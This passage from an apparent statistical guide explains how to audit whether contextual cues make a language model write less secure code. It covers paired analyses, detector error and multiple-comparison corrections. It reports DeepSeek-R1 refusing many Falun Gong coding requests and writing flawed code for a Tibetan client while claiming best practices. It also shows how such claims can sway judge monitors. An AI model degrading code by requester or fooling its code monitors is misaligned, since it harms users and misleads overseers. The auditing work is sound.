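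A narrow claim may be enough for an auditor looking for deliberate tampering. If naming a human rights group makes the model's code less safe on these 50 tasks, that needs an explanation even if the effect doesn't extend to other tasks. A company deciding whether to use the model for new projects needs the broader claim, with the floor included. The broader claim also requires tasks that resemble the company's work, because the formula assumes a random sample of tasks and cannot correct for a biased one.

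The average is also less informative when a context's effect varies between tasks. A context could raise the rate by 30 points on half the tasks and lower it by 30 on the other half, and the average change would be zero. A table showing the change for each task would reveal this.

### Choosing an analysis

Several standard methods account for repeated tasks, and they can give quite different results on the same data. Suppose an audit has 50 tasks, with 5 completions per task in each condition. In both conditions, no completion is vulnerable on 37 tasks and every completion is vulnerable on 5. On each of the remaining 8 tasks, 1 of 5 completions is vulnerable at baseline and 3 of 5 are vulnerable under the context. The overall rate rises from 13.2% to 19.6%.

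| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pooled comparison that ignores tasks | 0.053 |
| Standard error clustered by task | 0.004 |
| Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test | 0.0005 |
| Shuffling condition labels within tasks | 0.001 |
| Flipping the signs of whole tasks | 0.008 |

**Clustered standard errors** treat the task as the unit of analysis. The auditor calculates the rise on each task, averages the 50 rises, and divides their standard deviation by √50 to get the standard error. Here the average is 6.4 points and the standard error is 2.1. This method estimates the average rise on tasks like these, in percentage points, and its standard error includes both terms of the paired formula. A task that stays at 0% or 100% correctly counts as a rise of zero, because the context had no visible effect on it. The method is less reliable with few tasks. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the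 general version and reports that with 11 to 20, tests at the 5% level raise false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. For a simple average of task rises, using the t distribution, which allows for small samples, removes much of this problem.

**The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test** compares the conditions within each task and then combines the results. Each of the 8 tasks that changed has 4 vulnerable completions in total. If the context had no effect, 2 of the 4 would fall under the context on average, with a variance of 0.667. The audit found 3, an excess of 1. Over the 8 tasks, the excesses add up to 8 and the variances to 5.33, so the total excess is 8/√5.33 = 3.46 standard deviations. A task whose completions are all sound or all vulnerable adds no excess or variance, so it doesn't affect the result. *A method of assessing the sensitivity of the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test* defines the null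 hypothesis as equal rates in every group. Rejecting it therefore establishes an effect on some of the tested tasks, but doesn't show whether the effect would occur on other tasks. The test can also miss an effect that raises the rate on some tasks and lowers it on others, because the excesses cancel.

**Permutation within tasks** tests the same null hypothesis without relying on a bell curve. A program shuffles the labels "baseline" and "context" among the ten completions of each task, recalculates the total excess and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an excess at least as large as the observed one in either direction. Tasks at 0% or 100% don't change when shuffled, so they contribute nothing here either. In the SecDrift audit, this kind of test showed a significant difference where the pooled comparison showed none.

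Chandrahas's software library offers a different permutation test, which keeps each task's completions together and randomly flips the sign of the task's rise. In the invented data, only 8 tasks have a nonzero rise, all positive. Only 2 of the 2⁸ = 256 possible sign patterns are that extreme, so the p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. This is higher because the test is based on the 8 tasks whose results changed, not their 80 completions. The test is the better choice for a claim about tasks in general.

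**Mixed-effects logistic regression** models the odds of a vulnerability, which are the number of vulnerable completions divided by the number of sound ones. It treats the logarithm of the odds as the sum of a constant, an effect of the context and an adjustment for each task, and assumes that these adjustments follow a bell curve. It gives an odds ratio that compares the two conditions within the same task. On each of the 8 tasks that changed, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:2, an odds ratio of 6. The pooled totals give an odds ratio of only 1.6 because they include the 42 tasks that did not change. Kahan explains that both can be correct, since one compares patients within a hospital and the other compares patients across all hospitals, which correspond to tasks here. A reader who sees only "six times the odds" could miss that the average rise across all 50 tasks was 6.4 percentage points.

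Tasks at 0% or 100% cause the most trouble in regression. If the model estimates a separate constant for each task, the best estimate for a task with no flaws is minus infinity, and the software either drops the task or returns unstable numbers. The bell-curve assumption keeps the estimates finite, but it describes such tasks poorly. In Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's fitted model, the task adjustments have a standard deviation of about 5.5, so tasks one standard deviation above and below the average would differ in their odds by a factor of about 60,000. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran checked the result with Firth's method, which adds a small penalty that keeps estimates finite.

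The basic mixed model also assumes that the context multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. A claim about new tasks requires another term that lets the context's effect vary between tasks. Software does not always warn when a model is unsuitable. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, first fitted a model with a term for each question's subject but none for the question itself. The standard error was 0.0157 instead of 0.0130 because the model lost the benefit of pairing. In simulated yes-or-no data, the software sometimes estimated the variation between groups as zero and in effect ran an ordinary regression.

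Medical statisticians disagree about which method handles rare events best. *Accounting for center in the Early External Cephalic Version trials* calls the Mantel-Haenszel test suitable for many centres with few patients each. *Analysis of multicenter clinical trials with very low event rates* (Kim, Troxel and colleagues, 2020) simulated trials with event rates of 2% to 10% and found that Mantel-Haenszel methods had low power and that mixed models generally did best. All the methods had problems when the event rate was 2% and the trial had 500 participants or fewer. But the simulated centres were much more alike than coding tasks are, with within-centre correlations of at most 0.075, so the ranking may not hold for an audit.

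The choice of analysis can decide whether a result is significant. When Kahan reanalysed a trial of treatments for lung infection, the p-value for one comparison ranged from 0.04 to 0.13 depending on the method. An auditor should therefore choose the analysis before seeing the counts and, as Kim and colleagues advise, name a fallback in case the first method fails to produce an estimate. For most audits, the average rise across tasks is a sensible main result, because it is in percentage points and applies to similar tasks. Permutation within tasks is a good addition when few tasks show any flaws.

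## How do detector errors and refusals change the result?

The calculations so far assume the detector is always right. But a detector misses some vulnerable programs and flags some sound ones, and sometimes the model returns no program. If detector errors are equally common in every condition, they make a real rise look smaller, so the auditor needs more completions to detect it. If they are more common in one condition than another, they can hide a real rise or create a false one. A larger sample doesn't correct this bias, and it makes the wrong answer look more certain.

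### Equal errors

Sensitivity is the share of vulnerable programs that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of sound programs that it leaves unflagged. If the true vulnerability rate is p, the detector flags a share

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) = (1 − specificity) + J × p,

where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. When two conditions have the same sensitivity and specificity, the first term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

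observed rise = J × true rise.

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags sound and vulnerable programs equally often. The number of completions needed is roughly proportional to 1/J² because it depends on the inverse square of the rise.

A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a J of 0.8. It turns true rates of 19% and 27.2% into flagged rates of 25.2% and 31.8%, shrinking the rise from 8.2 points to 6.6. Dividing by J² alone would increase the required sample from 414 completions per condition to 647. The full formula gives 742, because false alarms also push the flagged rates closer to 50%, where counts vary more. The table compares this detector with two others that have the same J.

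| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged rates | Completions per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 19.0% and 27.2% | 414 |
| 80% | 100% | 15.2% and 21.8% | 549 |
| 90% | 90% | 25.2% and 31.8% | 742 |
| 100% | 80% | 35.2% and 41.8% | 863 |

False alarms cost more than misses here because most of the programs are sound.

Medical researchers faced the same problem in a trial with 2,512 patients. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, used a text classifier to find records of conversations about the goals of care. Used alone, the classifier had 82.5% sensitivity and 89.2% specificity, and would have increased the minimum detectable difference from 5.4 points to 7.6, close to the 7.5 obtained by dividing 5.4 by J. The researchers instead had people check the flagged passages, which removes the false alarms. They estimated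 that this method would keep 92.6% sensitivity, with people reading only 0.8% of all passages. An auditor who had people check every flagged program and achieved the same sensitivity would need 457 completions per condition.

### How accurate are the detectors?

CrowdStrike had a language model judge each answer on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, one person scored 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, or 77 of the 85 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 95%. Its F1 score was 0.89. F1 is 2T/(2T + E), where T is the number of answers correctly flagged as vulnerable and E is the total number of false alarms and misses, so the eight errors imply that T was between 31 and 34.

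CrowdStrike does not report how many of the eight errors were misses and how many were false alarms. J is between about 0.79 and 0.85 for any split, but with only 85 answers the true value could be well outside that range. If J was 0.8 in both conditions, the reported rise of 8.2 points corresponds to a true rise of about 10. The same arithmetic implies that the person marked at least 31 of the 85 answers (36%) as vulnerable, which is well above either rate CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1. The sample may have included answers from weaker models, in which case the judge's accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's code could be different.

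In the SecDrift study, the analysers Bandit and Semgrep flagged nothing in six of the nine task categories. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran then read 90 programs from those categories, 15 from each, and found 24 vulnerable. These included 14 of the 15 programs in the category for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser, and 7 of the 15 in the category for weak cryptography. In a separate check of 50 flagged findings, 92% were correct. Scaling these results up to all the programs in the study suggests that the analysers caught at most about 40% of the vulnerable ones. Because they flagged nothing in the weak cryptography category, the flagged rate would not have changed even if a context had doubled the rate of weak cryptography.

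*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) also reports poor results for such analysers. In one benchmark, 62.0% to 87.3% of working programs failed at least one security test, while the analysers flagged 4.2% to 5.6%. Across its benchmarks, the flags identified insecure code barely better than chance, so J was close to zero. An audit that relied on such a detector would lack adequate power with any practical number of completions.

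A detector can also get the total right while flagging the wrong programs. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 generated samples and found 61% of them secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but only 65% of its reports matched the human verdict. If 65% is the share of all samples that Semgrep classified correctly, its J was about 0.27, and detecting the 8.2-point rise would take about 7,400 completions per condition.

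Language-model judges may catch more vulnerabilities than static analyzers such as Bandit. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) compared several detectors with the combined verdict of five. Of the programs the combined verdict counted as vulnerable, Bandit flagged 21% and a language-model judge flagged 71%. But no person checked the combined verdict, and both detectors contributed to it.

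### Errors that differ between conditions

Suppose the true rate is 19% in both conditions and the detector has 90% sensitivity and specificity at baseline. Suppose also that the model writes longer programs under the context, and specificity falls to 85%. The detector would then flag 25.2% of baseline completions and 29.3% of those under the context. An audit with 414 completions per condition would report this false rise 26% of the time, and an audit with 5,000 would report it 99.5% of the time.

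A drop in detector sensitivity can also hide a real increase. If the true rate rises from 19% to 27.2% while sensitivity falls from 90% to 66%, the flagged rate stays at 25.2%.

Such differences are likely. SecDrift's industry contexts made programs 15% to 45% longer in the five models that always returned code, which gave the scanners more lines to flag. The programming language also matters because Bandit reads only Python, so it would miss every flaw if a context led the model to answer in PHP.

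Style affects how language-model judges rate code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that judges rated code more favourably when it had longer variable names or comments claiming it was correct, and sometimes accepted incorrect code as a result. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) lists a preference for certain lengths as a known bias of judges in software engineering. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote flawed code for a financial institution in Tibet and claimed that it followed PayPal's best practices. If a context makes such claims more common and they sway the judge, the judge will miss more flaws in that condition.

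Checking whether a detector's error rates are equal across conditions takes many hand-labelled programs. CrowdStrike checked 85 answers, fewer than one for each of the 121 wordings it tested. In SecDrift's human check, the analysers had missed flaws in 8 of 29 baseline programs and 6 of 32 programs written under an industry context. The difference is about 9 points, with a 95% interval from −12 to 30, so the check could not rule out a large imbalance. To detect a fall in specificity from 90% to 85% with 80% power, an auditor would have to hand-label 686 sound programs in each condition, and with that many labels would hardly need the detector.

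Making unequal errors less likely takes less work. A script can remove the comments and standardise the variable names, and the auditor can then show the judge the code without the prompt. Tests that attack the running program depend less on coding style, but they need a fixed interface. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran could run their functional tests only on baseline programs, because the contexts had changed function names, parameters and sometimes the task itself.

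### Correcting with hand-labelled programs

If the auditor knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity, the equation for the flagged rate can be solved for the true one:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a flagged rate of 25.2% gives an estimate of (0.252 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.19, which matches the true rate in the example.

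If the auditor uses the same sensitivity and specificity for both conditions, the correction divides the rise and its sampling error by the same J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The corrected rise better estimates the effect's size, but the test for whether there is any effect hardly changes. The correction also assumes that the detector's error rates are the same in both conditions.

Researchers disagree about how safe that assumption is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider it reasonable when the judge and its instructions stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it by comparing two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. One judge had a J of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate,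 but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, because dividing by a small J magnified the mistake. An audit compares code from a single model, so the detector's error rates may differ less, but a context that changes the code's style could still cause the same problem.

The alternative is to label programs separately in each condition, which prediction-powered inference does without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The auditor hand-labels a random sample from the condition, measures how far the detector's flagged rate exceeds the true rate in that sample, and subtracts the excess from the flagged rate for all completions in the condition. Suppose the detector flags 29.3% of all completions in one condition. In a hand-labelled sample of 200, it flags 58, but only 38 of the 200 are vulnerable. The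 excess is 10 points, so the estimated true rate is 19.3%. A refinement, PPI++, gives the detector's labels less weight when they are less informative, and almost none when the detector is useless.

Hand labels are now the scarce resource. The next table shows how many the auditor needs in each condition to detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% with 80% power. The figures are for a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, unlimited machine-marked completions and a separate correction for each condition. They come from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

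| Method | Hand-labelled programs per condition |
|---|---|
| Hand labels only, no detector | 411 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 329 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 227 |
| PPI++ | 182 |

A good detector can cut hand labelling by more than half, but a large share remains. At lower rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction can be worse than ignoring the detector. With this detector, the correction beats hand labels alone only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%, according to the formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues.

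Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, but it requires the labelled programs to resemble the rest. If the auditor reuses labels from a set with a different vulnerability rate, prediction-powered inference is biased, while Rogan-Gladen still works as long as sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Drawing the labelled programs at random from each condition avoids this problem.

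A test has less power when the detector's error rates must be estimated than when they are known. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated tests of whether a model's failure rate was below a limit, using 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels. Every practical method had less power than a hypothetical test with known error rates. They also advise against choosing a judge with the same labels used to correct for its errors, because the chosen judge's error rates would look too low.

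The margin of error has to account for both the uncertainty from labelling and the repetition of tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did something similar when it corrected a language model's judgements of whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were alike. In each of 10,000 simulated repetitions, it resampled whole papers and drew new values of sensitivity and specificity, based on 164 hand-labelled pairs. An auditor would resample whole tasks rather than whole papers.

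Hand labels contain errors too. The two SecDrift reviewers initially agreed on only 83% of the 90 programs, and every disagreement was about whether a program was secure or had a flaw that the analysers missed. Labellers who know which condition a program came from may also judge it more harshly, so the auditor should hide the condition from them.

### Refusals and empty answers

CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases, DeepSeek-R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then refused to write it. The auditor has to decide whether to count refused requests in the denominator of the vulnerability rate.

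Suppose a model answers all 1,000 baseline requests, and 190 of the programs it returns are vulnerable. With a context added, it refuses 450 of 1,000 requests, and 154 of the 550 programs it returns are vulnerable.

| Denominator | Baseline | Context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs returned | 190/1,000 = 19% | 154/550 = 28% | +9 points |
| Requests sent | 190/1,000 = 19% | 154/1,000 = 15.4% | −3.6 points |

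If we treat the draws as independent, both changes are significant at the 5% level, but in opposite directions. The first rate describes the code that customers receive, while the second is the share of requests that end in a vulnerable program. A model that refused every request would get the best possible score on the second rate, zero.

Neither rate shows whether the context made the model write worse code. Suppose half of the tasks are risky, with a vulnerability rate of 30%, and half are simple, with a rate of 8%, for an average of 19%. If the context leads the model to refuse 90% of the simple requests and none of the risky ones, then 1,000 requests yield 500 risky programs, 150 of them vulnerable, and 50 simple programs, 4 of them vulnerable. These counts match the table, even though the model's code is no worse on either kind of task.

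Comparing the conditions task by task removes this distortion, provided that the model answers each task at least sometimes in both. We still don't know how many of the programs it refused to write would have been vulnerable. The context's rate would have been 15.4% if all 450 had been sound and 60.4% if all had been vulnerable. Limits that wide are of little use, but with 2% refusals they would be only 2 points apart.

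Published studies handle refusals differently. Munir and colleagues included refusals in a fixed total of 700 completions per condition and counted them as not vulnerable unless they contained flawed code. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran counted only the programs returned. CrowdStrike does not say whether its denominator included refusals.

The choice of denominator matters most for DeepSeek-R1 in the SecDrift study. The model returned code for only 327 of 765 prompts (43%), and the analysers flagged 6 of those programs, which is 1.8% of the programs but 0.8% of the prompts. It gave empty answers to 78% of the baseline prompts and 56% of the prompts with industry contexts. Its baseline therefore includes just 10 programs. None of them was flagged, but the exact 95% upper limit on the flagged rate is still 26%.

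Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran attribute the empty answers to the model, because the service hosting it reported no errors. The study's cap of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per response may also have contributed, since DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning first and could sometimes have reached the cap before answering. Repeating some of the prompts with a higher cap would show whether it did.

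Missing answers can also distort an average across several models. Because DeepSeek-R1 answered more often under industry contexts, it supplied 8% of the programs there but only 4% at baseline. Its programs had few flags, so they lowered the industry rate more than the baseline rate. Without DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two conditions shrinks from 2.7 points to 2.4.

An auditor should report the number of requests, refusals, empty answers and programs for each condition. A large difference in refusal rates between conditions is itself a finding, and an auditor needs only about 15 requests per condition to distinguish a rate of 45% from one of 1%.

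## How are false findings controlled when many contexts are tested?

Suppose an auditor tests 120 contexts at the 5% level and none of them affects the model's code. On average, 0.05 × 120 = 6 of the tests will still come out significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%, and it would be higher still with more contexts.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false finding in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of an auditor's reported findings that are false, counted as zero when the auditor reports none. Three standard corrections each limit one of these rates and need only the list of p-values.

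### Three corrections, step by step

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten contexts and a 5% significance level, the auditor reports a finding only if its p-value is at most 0.05/10 = 0.005. The chance of at least one false finding, called the family-wise error rate, is never more than the sum of the chances of a false finding in each test. It is therefore at most 10 × 0.005 = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

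In Holm's procedure, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and reports those before it. This also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Suppose three of the ten contexts have real effects and seven are harmless. At most three contexts can come before the first harmless one, so its threshold is at most 0.05/7. The chance that any of the seven harmless contexts has a p-value that low is at most 5%. As *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling* points out, Holm's procedure always rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni's, so an auditor who only needs a list of findings loses nothing by using it.

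Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a procedure that limits the false discovery rate instead. The auditor again sorts the p-values, but compares the i-th smallest with i × 0.05/10, starting from the largest. The auditor stops at the first p-value within its threshold and reports that context and all those with smaller p-values. The reasoning is that ten harmless contexts tested at a threshold t would give 10t false findings on average. If the auditor reports k contexts at the threshold k × 0.05/10, that average is 0.05k, or 5% of the number reported.

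The table applies the three procedures to ten invented p-values. Each cell shows the threshold and whether the auditor reports the context.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005, yes | 0.0050, yes | 0.005, yes |
| 2 | 0.0031 | 0.005, yes | 0.0056, yes | 0.010, yes |
| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.005, no | 0.0063, yes | 0.015, yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005, no | 0.0071, no | 0.020, yes |
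| 5 | 0.023 | 0.005, no | 0.0083, no | 0.025, yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005, no | 0.0100, no | 0.030, no |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.005, no | 0.0125, no | 0.035, no |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.005, no | 0.0167, no | 0.040, no |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.005, no | 0.0250, no | 0.045, no |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.005, no | 0.0500, no | 0.050, no |

Without correction, the auditor would report six contexts. Bonferroni reduces this to two, Holm to three and Benjamini-Hochberg to five. The fourth-smallest p-value is slightly above its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, but the auditor still reports that context because the fifth-smallest is within its threshold.

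### An accusation or a shortlist

Benjamini and Hochberg consider family-wise control important when an overall conclusion is likely to be wrong if any one of the findings behind it is wrong. An auditor who publicly accuses a developer of shipping a model that writes less safe code for particular customers is in this position, because a single false finding could be the whole basis of the accusation. Holm's procedure or another family-wise method is therefore the right choice.

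An auditor who is only choosing contexts for a second round of sampling can tolerate some false leads. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals for new drugs, where the aim is to avoid missing good candidates without burdening the next phase with too many false leads. Their procedure suits an auditor's shortlist because the auditor has the same aim.

The choice of correction can decide whether a study's main result counts as significant. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 outcomes from a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. Under the Bonferroni correction, three differences were significant, and these concerned bleeding and allergic reactions. Benjamini and Hochberg's own procedure added a fourth, the lower death rate in hospital, which had a p-value of 0.0095 and was one of the trial's main claims.

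A false discovery rate of 5% applies to the reported findings as a whole, and those near the threshold are more doubtful than those with the smallest p-values. Whether a finding is reported also depends on which other contexts are tested. Suppose the auditor added 15 prompts that obviously make code worse, such as an instruction to ignore security, to the ten contexts above. The p-value of 0.041 would then rank 21st out of 25, with a threshold of 21 × 0.05/25 = 0.042, and the auditor would report it. Prompts with known effects therefore don't belong among the tested contexts.

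Many nominally significant results can be good evidence that some effects are real without showing which ones. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, tested 60 combinations of prompt feature and task type for an association with accuracy. They found 11 significant results, compared with about three expected by chance alone. Two of the 11 survived the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They treat those two as confirmed and the other nine as leads.

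### What the correction costs

Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% with 80% power takes 414 completions per condition for a single comparison. With 120 contexts, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.05/120 = 0.00042, so the observed rise must be at least 3.53 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Maintaining 80% power then takes about 1,008 completions per condition. With only 414, power would fall to 23%.

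| Contexts tested | Significance level for each | Completions per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 414 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 702 |
| 120 | 0.00042 | 1,008 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 1,266 |

The number of completions needed per condition grows slowly as more contexts are tested, because the tails of the bell curve are so thin that a slightly higher threshold excludes most of the extra false findings. Most of the increase in total completions comes from having more contexts to sample. Sampling 120 contexts and a baseline equally takes about 122,000 completions. Making the baseline √120 ≈ 11 times as large as each context sample reduces this to about 67,000, with 511 for each context and 5,600 for the baseline.

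Sampling in two rounds requires even fewer completions. Suppose one of the 120 contexts has a real rise of 8.2 points. The auditor first tests all 120 without correction, with enough completions for 90% power (294 per context). About seven contexts pass, six of them harmless. The auditor then takes fresh samples for those seven and for the baseline, and applies Bonferroni to seven tests, again with 90% power (560 per context). The two rounds together take about 44,000 completions and have 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% power. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%, because the final claim uses only the second sample.

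The number of completions the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires depends on how many contexts have real effects, because each finding loosens the threshold for the others. If 12 of the 120 contexts raised the vulnerability rate by 8.2 percentage points, an audit that divided its completions equally among contexts would need about 724 per condition to detect 80% of the 12. If only one context had a real effect, the audit would need nearly as many completions as it would with the Bonferroni correction.

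Strict thresholds also depend more on the bell-curve approximation, which is least accurate far from the centre. *Mind the Cap* (2026), a study of how output-length limits affect language models in several languages, checked its method at a threshold of 0.05/6, found slightly too many false positives, and multiplied every p-value by 1.3 to compensate. With 120 contexts the threshold is 20 times stricter, so a similar check by simulation is worth running.

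### Comparisons that share a baseline

Comparisons that share a baseline have a correlation of 0.5 when all samples are the same size, which lowers the family-wise error rate. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good language models, whose six pairwise comparisons are correlated because each model appears in three of them. Without correction, at least one comparison was significant in 19% of simulations, compared with 26% for independent tests. With 120 harmless contexts and a shared baseline, the uncorrected chance of at least one false positive is about 81%, compared with 99.8% for independent tests.

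The average number of false findings is still six, so audits that have any must have more of them on average. In about 8% of such audits, an unlucky baseline sample would make 20 or more of the 120 harmless contexts significant, nearly all in the same direction. If the tests were independent, this would happen in fewer than 1 in 100,000 audits. The larger baseline recommended above reduces the correlation to 0.08 and makes these clusters much rarer.

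Bonferroni remains valid under any correlation but becomes stricter than necessary. For 120 contexts and samples of equal size, its true family-wise error rate is about 2.8%. Dunnett's test, designed for comparing several treatments with one control, accounts for the correlation and sets the threshold so that the rate is 5%. This lowers the threshold from 3.53 to about 3.34 standard errors and the completions needed per condition from 1,008 to about 920. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, call Dunnett's test the best correction for such trials. It improves little on Bonferroni when the baseline sample is large, because the correlation is then low. Software must also allow for the unequal sample sizes. GraphPad warns that older versions of its Prism statistics program gave slightly wrong results for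 Dunnett's test when sample sizes differed.

The permutation max-T method estimates the effect of the correlation from the data instead of assuming a bell curve. It works as follows:

1. For each context, the auditor divides the observed rise by its standard error.
2. A program shuffles the condition labels among all completions of the same task, including the baseline completions.
3. It recalculates the standardised rise for every context and records only the largest.
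4. It repeats the shuffle several thousand times.
5. The corrected p-value for a context is the share of shuffles in which the largest standardised rise was at least as large as the one observed for that context.

For a two-sided test, the program ignores the sign. Each shuffle gives all contexts the same new baseline, so the shuffled results have the same correlation as the real ones. The method also accounts for difficult tasks that contexts share. The family-wise error rate is correct by construction if no context has any effect, but only approximately correct if some do, because their extra flaws enter the shuffled pool.

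The auditor compares the corrected p-value directly with 0.05, so 10,000 shuffles are plenty. If the auditor instead runs a separate permutation test for each context and applies Bonferroni, each p-value must be compared with 0.05/120. As Chandrahas notes, a test with B shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so each test needs at least 2,399 shuffles to reach that threshold, and many more to estimate such a small p-value precisely.

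In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared eleven ways of handling multiple tests on simulated evaluation data. For yes-or-no outcomes, the family-wise error rate was 2.3% with Bonferroni and 3.5% with Romano-Wolf, a version of max-T that removes each finding before testing the rest, as Holm's procedure does. Romano-Wolf raised the chance of showing that the best system beat every other only slightly, from 21.0% to 22.8%. It could give too many false findings when one outcome was very rare, so Arawjo advises against it if any condition has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. Many audits of specific flaws will have so few cases, and Holm's procedure with an exact test is safer for them.

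The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or positively correlated, according to *Bon-EV*. Comparisons with a shared baseline are positively correlated, although the proof covers one-sided tests better than two-sided ones. The procedure limits only the average rate over many audits, and a shared baseline makes individual audits vary more, so most will have no false findings and a few will have many.

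The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence between tests. It divides every Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m for m tests, as *A web application for the design of multi-arm clinical trials* describes. This sum is 2.93 for ten tests, and the procedure would report only the first two of the ten p-values above. For 120 tests the sum is 5.37, so the thresholds for the five smallest p-values are stricter than Bonferroni's. An auditor who expects only a few real effects would do better with Holm's procedure, which also works under any dependence and gives a stronger guarantee.

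### What counts as the family

A correction for multiple comparisons must count every test the auditor ran. An auditor might test 120 contexts in 5 models, look at 4 classes of vulnerability separately, use 2 detectors and try 2 cut-offs on a judge's severity scale. That makes 9,600 possible comparisons, and at the 5% level about 480 would be significant by chance. If the auditor reports the most striking one and corrects only for 120 contexts, the real error rate will be much higher than the stated one.

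Bender and Lange (2001), in *Adjusting for multiple testing*, recommend family-wise control whenever the results of a defined group of tests lead to one conclusion. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) states that "Families group tests by their claims, not by convenience." The claim "this model writes less safe code for some customers" could have been supported by a test of any context, vulnerability class, detector or cut-off, so all of these tests belong to one family. A claim about another developer's model can have its own family, but if the auditor tests five models and announces that at least one is unsafe, the tests of all five belong to the same family.

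Medical researchers disagree about whether to correct for multiple comparisons in trials that compare several treatments with one control. Molloy and colleagues think that no correction is needed if the treatments are distinct, because nobody would correct for them in separate trials. They call for a correction when the treatments are doses of the same drug, since success with any dose would support the claim that the drug works. They note that the *New England Journal of Medicine* requires a correction in both situations. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* (Wason and Robertson, 2020) proposes controlling the false discovery rate as a compromise. The contexts in an audit usually resemble doses, because a significant result for any of them would support the same accusation.

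Comparisons that the auditor makes but does not report still count toward the correction. When Chandrahas re-examined a published ranking of nine language models, only the eight gaps between adjacent models were of interest, but the ranking implied 36 comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps were not significant.

Whether a finding remains significant can depend on the size of the family, meaning the set of tests corrected together. Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, tested whether different reasoning instructions help models write database queries and data-analysis programs. They compared each instruction with a shared baseline that had none. None of the 252 comparisons in their main family was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In a narrower analysis of questions in non-technical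 wording, a prefix of scrambled reasoning text improved the accuracy of three models by 6.6 to 7.9 points. These three gains were significant after correction in a family of 18 tests but not in one of 72.

Because all of these families can be defended, the auditor has to choose one before seeing the results. Afterwards, it is too easy to justify the family in which the interesting result remains significant. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that researchers should specify measures of bias in advance. A plan for a vulnerability audit should list the contexts, models, vulnerability classes, detector, cut-off and correction, with a date that outsiders can check. An auditor who invents new contexts in response to earlier results has no fixed list and needs other methods, such as e-values.

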